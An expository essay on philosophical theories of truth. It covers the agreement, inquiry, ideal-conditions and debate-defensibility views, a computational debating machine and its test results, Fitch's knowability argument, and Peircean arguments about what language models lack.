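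The agreement view is the easiest to reject. Two people can agree at once and still miss an answer that their evidence contains, as Alice and Bob did, and a locked-in population can agree on an error permanently. The agreement view also rules out the possibility that everybody was wrong. If the engineers approve the bridge and it collapses under the first lorry, they will change their minds. The view implies that the bridge was strong enough until they did, although nothing about the steel had changed.

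### Peirce and the end of inquiry

The best-known version of the inquiry view comes from the American philosopher Charles Peirce (1839–1914). He identified truth with "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". The agreement has to come from investigation, which distinguishes his position from the agreement view. Peirce contrasted science with three other ways of settling belief: refusing to consider contrary evidence, accepting what an institution dictates, and choosing whatever seems most elegant or coherent. All three can produce agreement, but he thought only people using the scientific method try to fit their beliefs to something that doesn't depend on those beliefs.

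Legg (2014) explains in *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth* that the "end" of inquiry is its aim, not a date when it finishes. Peirce compared truth to π. A calculation can keep adding decimal places and get closer to π without ever reaching it, but π is still a definite number. Peirce hoped the errors in science would shrink in the same way. Bertrand Russell objected that the last man on earth would be too busy keeping warm to have wise opinions, but his objection wrongly takes "end" to mean the last day of inquiry rather than its aim.

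Peirce thought that people fully understand a concept only when they know what to expect if it applies. Someone who understands "hard" expects a hard table to hold up their lunch. Similarly, someone who calls a claim true should expect further inquiry not to overturn it. Peirce was not trying to replace the dictionary definition of truth. On Legg's reading, his account is compatible with the familiar idea that true beliefs correspond to reality, and also explains what difference truth makes to an inquirer, which that idea leaves out.

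This account relies heavily on experience. Peirce imagined persuading himself, and everyone who had seen it, that the inkstand on his table was an optical illusion. Cameras, scales and new witnesses would eventually force them to admit it was there. He wanted inquirers to be ready to "dump" a "whole cart-load of beliefs" as soon as experience went against them.

W. V. O. Quine doubted that the comparison with π makes sense, because numbers can be nearer to one another but theories have no measure of distance. Legg replies that scientists can compare two theories without measuring how far either is from the truth. A theory moves closer to the truth if it gains a hypothesis that makes a new and successful prediction, even if some of its other predictions seem to fail. For example, Copernicus's theory implied that Mercury and Venus should appear to change noticeably in size over the year. Observers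 at the time didn't see this, but the theory's successes were striking enough to win over a growing number of astronomers.

Mark Johnston objected that inquiry cannot end in a complete theory from which every truth follows, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent, axiomatized theory that covers arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. But Peirce needs only that each question would be answered at some time, which could be true even if there is never a time when all questions have been answered.

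### Ideal conditions for agreement

Jürgen Habermas, after whom the Habermas Machine is named, proposed in the 1970s that a claim is true if everyone would agree to it in an ideal discussion. Anyone able to speak may join, question any claim and make their own, and no pressure keeps them from doing so. Only the better argument may change anyone's mind. This version of the agreement view replaces actual agreement with agreement under fair conditions.

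Hilary Putnam suggested in 1981 that truth is idealised rational acceptability, meaning that a statement is true if people would be justified in accepting it under the best possible conditions for judging it. Like a physicist's frictionless surface, these conditions may never exist, but people can get close enough for the idea to be useful. Putnam's conditions for judging whether there is a chair in his study included being in the study with the lights on, good eyesight and a clear head.

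In 1992 Crispin Wright offered an account that avoids describing ideal conditions. He called a statement "superassertible" if people have or could get a justification for it that would survive any amount of further checking and any improvement in information. His account and Putnam's both closely resemble the inquiry view, since they allow for new evidence as well as new arguments. Wright did not claim that truth is superassertibility on every subject. The definition suits comedy better than astronomy, for instance, because it is hard to see how a joke could be funny if no one could ever find it funny.

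### A debating machine as a test of truth

In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I* (2023), Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues tried to turn ideas like these into software. They started from a tradition in which an argument is reasonable if no opponent in a debate with fixed rules has a strategy that defeats it. Taken alone, this standard lets an opponent win by contradicting everything, so they required challengers to be coherent too. A side does well if its statements support one another and hold up against attack.

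Their scoring program, ArgRank, works in three steps:

1. A language model reads every pair of statements in a debate and estimates how strongly one supports the other, from 0 (an outright attack) through 0.5 (neutral) to 1 (full support).
2. PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages, then gives each statement a share of authority. A statement gains authority when statements that have authority themselves support it.
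3. Each side's score is the average authority of its statements, scaled so that all the scores add up to 1.

Suppose each of two sides makes two statements, and the links between statements are weighted by how well they agree. The first side's statements support each other, so the links between them have a weight of 0.9. The second side's statements contradict each other, so their links have a weight of 0.1, as do all links between the two sides. If no statement links to itself, PageRank with its usual settings gives the first side about 74% of the total authority. The calculation does not depend on the subject of the debate, so the first side would get the same share if it were consistently defending a flat Earth.

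ArgRank did poorly even at judging debates. In 35 short debates that ChatGPT had helped to write, it picked the same winner as a majority of three human judges 54% of the time, which is close to chance. An older method agreed with the judges 80% of the time, but people first had to translate each debate into formal arguments and decide which considerations outweighed which.

Bricman and colleagues also tested the models behind the first step on elementary logic. In one valid argument, the dog barks if it detects an intruder, and it isn't barking, so it hasn't detected an intruder. A similar argument, that the dog hasn't detected an intruder and so isn't barking, is invalid because it may be barking at a cat. The score was in effect the chance that a model would rate a random valid argument above a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5. It fell from 0.70 for the smallest model, which had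 22 million parameters, to 0.48 for the largest, which had 304 million.

When the researchers shuffled the same sentences into odder arguments, such as one about a dog that stays silent when it detects an intruder, models of every size scored close to chance. Even the smallest model's score of 0.70 therefore probably reflected how plausible the sentences sounded, not whether the conclusion followed. These results are dated, since the models were tiny and specialised, and later AI systems have proved theorems with the help of proof assistants.

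### How much effort it takes to defeat a claim

Debaters with limited resources can't show that a position is beyond refutation, but they can show how hard it is to refute. Bricman and colleagues call this bounded defensibility. They measure a debater's power as its computing resources multiplied by how efficiently it uses them. The defensibility of position A is then

δ(A) = the smallest d such that a challenger with d times the defender's power reliably defeats A

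The challenger may argue from any position. If δ(A) is 10, a challenger needs at least ten times the defender's power to win, and if δ(A) is 0.1, a tenth is enough. Running many debates averages out luck. The measure is supposed to show a position's standing and is not presented as a definition of truth.

Two cases show that truth can't be defined as defensibility, so the defence view fails. The first is a question on which nobody has evidence, such as whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is even. The case for "even" is exactly as strong as the case for "odd", so the two claims are equally defensible. No critic can refute either, so both would be true on the defence view, which is impossible.

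In the second case, evidence exists but the arguers can't get it. Ancient astronomers argued that if the Earth moved around the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift over the year, but nobody could see this shift. It is far too small for the naked eye, and Friedrich Bessel made the first convincing measurement of it in 1838. A debater with a thousand times the power would still have lacked the measurement, because δ includes computing power and skill but not access to instruments such as telescopes.

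### Is every unchallenged claim true?

The final chapter of *Elements*, "Truth, Debate, Machines", removes these limits. It imagines a machine with perfect engineering and unlimited time and computing power, which searches for challenges to a claim until none are left. Bricman and colleagues propose that such a machine should aim for truth by the following rule:

P is true if and only if there is no coherent challenge to P

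They regard one half of the rule as nearly a matter of definition. A challenge that nobody could ever defeat would be a reason why P is false, so a true claim has no such challenge. The other half, that a claim is true if it has no coherent challenge, assumes much more, as they show in four steps:

1. If every unchallengeable claim is true, then every false claim has a coherent challenge.
2. When P is false, "not P" is true, and a challenge to P is a reason to accept "not P".
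3. After an exhaustive search, the only challenges left are ones that nothing can defeat, so the reason is a sufficient one.
4. Every truth therefore has a sufficient reason.

The last line is the principle of sufficient reason, which the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz named in the 17th century. It is hard to refute by example, because a counterexample would be a truth with no reason behind it, and proving that truth may supply a reason. Bricman and colleagues also cite five studies by Partington, Vesga and Nichols as strong support for the principle, though not proof. In these studies, people consistently assumed that facts must have explanations, even when nobody could know those explanations.

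But the argument seems to conflate two kinds of reason, an explanation of why something happened and evidence that it did. If a coin fell in an empty room and then melted, there is an explanation for how it landed, but possibly no evidence that any debater could use. Conversely, the click of a detector is good evidence that a radioactive atom has decayed, even if, as many physicists think, nothing explains why it decayed at that moment. A debating machine needs every truth to have evidence, but the principle of sufficient reason implies only that every truth has an explanation. The participants in those studies distinguished between explanations and evidence.

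The chapter argues against automation, a conclusion the writers say they regret. The search for challenges might never finish. People could check the machine's answers only against what they already knew, so they would have little reason to trust it on anything new. A machine with no access to the world could also invent a consistent universe in which a false claim was true, and use it to defend the claim. The search for challenges therefore has to include observation, such as looking at the ledge when the claim is that someone's keys are there. Adding this requirement moves their account of truth from the defence view to the inquiry view. They recommend using such a machine to contribute new arguments to human debates, not to settle them.

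### Judgements that survive further questions

Koralus, who wants AI to question people rather than steer them, also uses stability as a standard. He thinks that human reason aims at "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek for questioning), a state in which no question from an appropriate range would change a person's judgement. For example, someone who thinks that knowledge is justified true belief may change their mind when asked whether a person who looks at a stopped watch can know the time. If the watch stopped at twelve and the person happens to look at it at noon, their belief that it is noon is true and justified, but most people say that they don't know the time.

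Nobody has to go through all the questions. A person who has stocked the fridge with care can eat whatever is in it and expect that longer reflection would lead to much the same meal. The range of questions is also limited. Scientists needn't consider whether an evil demon is faking their data, and guests at a good dinner needn't ask whether there is a better one elsewhere. Communities work out over time which questions matter. Koralus accepts that no one can settle the right range permanently, since that would take another inquiry, which would need its own range of questions.

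He doesn't offer equilibrium as a definition of truth, and his own example shows why it couldn't be one. A philosophy tutor and a student may both reach equilibrium on the same questions and still disagree, because they start from different intuitions. If they disagree about whether an act was wrong, and the question has a correct answer, one of them is mistaken despite having reached equilibrium. Equilibrium is more useful for testing whether a belief is a person's own and for finding weak beliefs, since a judgement that someone abandons at the first good question was poorly supported.

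### Facts that left no evidence

Facts whose evidence has disappeared are a problem for the inquiry view. J. J. C. Smart's example was whether Winston Churchill sneezed exactly twice more than Franklin Roosevelt on a certain day in 1941. Hartry Field's was the number of dinosaurs that ever lived. If no inquiry could settle these questions, the inquiry view seems to imply that they have no true answer, even though Churchill sneezed a definite number of times that day.

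Peirce replied that nobody can be sure what people will know in a few hundred years. He often recalled that the philosopher Auguste Comte had said science could never discover the chemical composition of the stars, shortly before scientists learned to determine it from starlight. This is a good reason not to give up on a question, but it doesn't show that every lost fact can be recovered. For example, the only remaining trace of an event might be light that left the Earth in 1941. That light is now about 85 light-years away, and nobody who sets out from here can catch it.

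A defender of the inquiry view could say instead that a claim is true if inquirers in the right place at the right time would have settled on it. Someone could have followed Churchill around and counted his sneezes. This definition works for claims about how many times he sneezed, but it fails for the claim that nobody counted. That claim may well be true, but it would have been false if someone had been there to count.

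### Fitch's argument

In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch turned this difficulty into a proof. Let C be the claim that Churchill sneezed an even number of times that day and nobody ever knows that he did. Suppose C is true. Could anyone know C?

1. Anyone who knew C would know both halves of it.
2. They would therefore know that Churchill sneezed an even number of times.
3. That would make the second half of C false, and so C itself would be false.
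4. Nobody can know something false, so nobody can know C.

If p is the claim about the sneezes and Kp means "someone at some time knows p", then C is p ∧ ¬Kp. C can't be known, because K(p ∧ ¬Kp) implies both Kp and ¬Kp. So if every truth could be known, no claim like C would be true, and every truth would be known by someone at some time. That is absurd, so some truths can't be known.

Michael Dummett responded by requiring only simple statements to be knowable and working out the truth of compound ones from their parts. C can then be true without being knowable as a whole. Neil Tennant limited the requirement to claims that someone could know without contradiction, which excludes C. Both repairs avoid Fitch's contradiction, but neither solves the problem of lost facts. The statement that Churchill sneezed an even number of times is simple, and someone could know it without contradiction,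 but no evidence is left to settle it.

### The trouble with ideal conditions

Theories that appeal to ideal conditions face a different problem, because it is hard to say what makes conditions ideal without mentioning truth. Habermas's rules govern how people treat each other, and ancient astronomers who followed them perfectly would still have failed to see the stars shift. Ideal inquirers therefore also need good evidence. This has to mean evidence that tends to point to the truth, not just a lot of evidence, because a large collection of forged documents would only mislead them further. Putnam's conditions for judging whether there is a chair in his study also presuppose truth, since good eyesight is eyesight that shows what is there.

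Wright's account doesn't require anyone to describe ideal conditions, and it works for forgeries that someone could eventually expose. But if a forgery were so good that no further inquiry could detect it, the false claim it supported would be superassertible. Someone who holds the independence view can say that everyone would be wrong forever. Wright would have to say either that such a forgery is impossible or that superassertibility isn't the same as truth on that subject.

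Circularity ruins a definition, but it may do little harm to an account of how two ideas are connected, and Putnam said that he wasn't trying to reduce truth to something simpler. But both he and Habermas later gave up their theories of truth. Putnam came to think that some claims, such as that there happen to be no intelligent extraterrestrials, could be true even if nobody could ever verify them. Habermas decided in the 1990s that truth about the world goes beyond even ideally justified agreement, but he kept his theory for moral rightness. That division makes sense, because nothing in the physical world can show that everyone is wrong about a fair rule for sharing the washing-up.

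### Convergence as a hope

Peirce's later writing suggests a way to keep much of the inquiry view without claiming that inquiry can settle everything. In a 1908 letter to Lady Welby, he denied that enough inquiry would infallibly lead each person to some belief, and said only that such a belief was what he called truth. Legg follows Christopher Hookway in reading convergence as a regulative hope, meaning an assumption that guides conduct whether or not it can be proved. For example, detectives investigating a murder act as if the evidence will reveal its solution, but they don't need to believe that every murder can be solved.

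The hope also answers Quine's worry that two incompatible theories might fit all possible experience equally well. That may be possible, but inquirers who assumed it at the first disagreement would stop looking for an experiment that could decide between the theories. Peirce thought it far worse to block the road of inquiry than to try out a foolish theory. Fitch's argument doesn't undermine the hope either, because someone can hope to answer a particular question without claiming that every truth is knowable.

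Taken strictly, Peirce's words in the letter still imply, oddly, that there is no truth about how many times Churchill sneezed if no inquiry would ever settle the number. The simplest remedy is to accept the independence view of what truth is and use Peirce to explain what people commit themselves to when they call a claim true. They should expect the claim to survive further evidence and be ready to drop it if it doesn't.

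Legg would probably disagree. She argues that talk of facts that are undetectable in principle is meaningless, because such facts make no difference to anyone's experience. But Churchill's sneezes were detectable in principle, since anyone in the room could have heard them, and it would be strange if the question had lost its meaning as the witnesses died. The independence view also doesn't need a grand theory of how words match the world. "Churchill sneezed twice" is true if and only if Churchill sneezed twice, and that condition does not involve inquirers.

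For factual claims, then, the independence view survives, and so does the inquiry view as a guide to conduct, but the agreement and defence views do not. For judgements about what is funny or fair, a version of the inquiry view or of idealised agreement may still fully explain what it means to be right.

### What language models lack

If inquiry needs experience, it matters whether language models have any. Legg addresses this in *Peirce and Generative AI* using Peirce's three kinds of sign. A symbol, such as the word "city", refers to something by convention. An index is directly connected to its object, as yellow light in the sky is to a bushfire. An icon shares its object's structure, as a map does. Legg argues that models have captured the associations between symbols in extraordinary detail but lack indices and icons.

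She illustrates what is missing with an imaginary species of bright pink beetle. Someone finds one and names it, which ties a new word to a real insect. Other people look for more specimens, find that the shape varies with temperature, and revise their idea of the species. The name gets its meaning from the community's continuing contact with the beetles. A model trained on the resulting papers learns how the name relates to other words, but it can't check those relations against actual beetles.

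Other philosophers give different accounts of what language models lack. Legg describes Lisa Titus's argument that a model's internal states don't have the right causal connections to the things they seem to represent. Patrick Butlin thinks that a plain language model can't understand human language but that a chatbot can, because it acts as an agent and performs tasks involving familiar objects. Legg finds this distinction arbitrary, since a plain model that completes a prompt is also performing a task.

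Legg's claim about icons is now out of date. She uses "icons" to mean mainly the structure of logic, and her evidence includes an exchange in which ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. She also cites a 2024 test of propositional logic on which ChatGPT scored 48% and GPT-4 64%. AI systems that write formal proofs now follow logical structure very well, at least when a proof assistant checks their work.

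Legg's claim about indices is stronger, but it doesn't describe a permanent limit. Most people have never been to Antarctica and know about it through words that trace back to someone who has. A model's training text has similar origins, though the model can't go and look when two accounts conflict. A system that reads a live thermometer, runs a program or controls a laboratory instrument does receive signals caused by the world, and causation is one of the connections that make an index in Peirce's theory. Legg doubts that models as currently built could join a community of inquiry as tireless researchers. A sensor alone wouldn't satisfy her, because inquirers also have to care about the question, act on their beliefs and keep testing them together. She makes the same point about the thousands of species of bacteria that the geneticist Craig Venter reportedly found by sequencing DNA from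 the sea, each of which is little more than an unusual string of letters until somebody studies it.

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel draw the opposite lesson from chatbots. They argue that because chatbots produce fluent text with no author behind it, people should give up the idea of a single truth that authorises what anyone says, and accept that societies negotiate standards of truth. Legg replies that they consider only two options, a truth that stands apart from all human practice and no single truth. In Legg's view, they overlook Peirce's option, in which people reach one truth by acting on the world together.

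A model's statement can be true even if the model has no contact with what it describes. If a chatbot says that a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry, the statement is true if the bridge can. But if two models have only the bridge's drawings, and the drawings don't show a cracked weld, no amount of debate will reveal it. A person or an instrument has to examine the steel.
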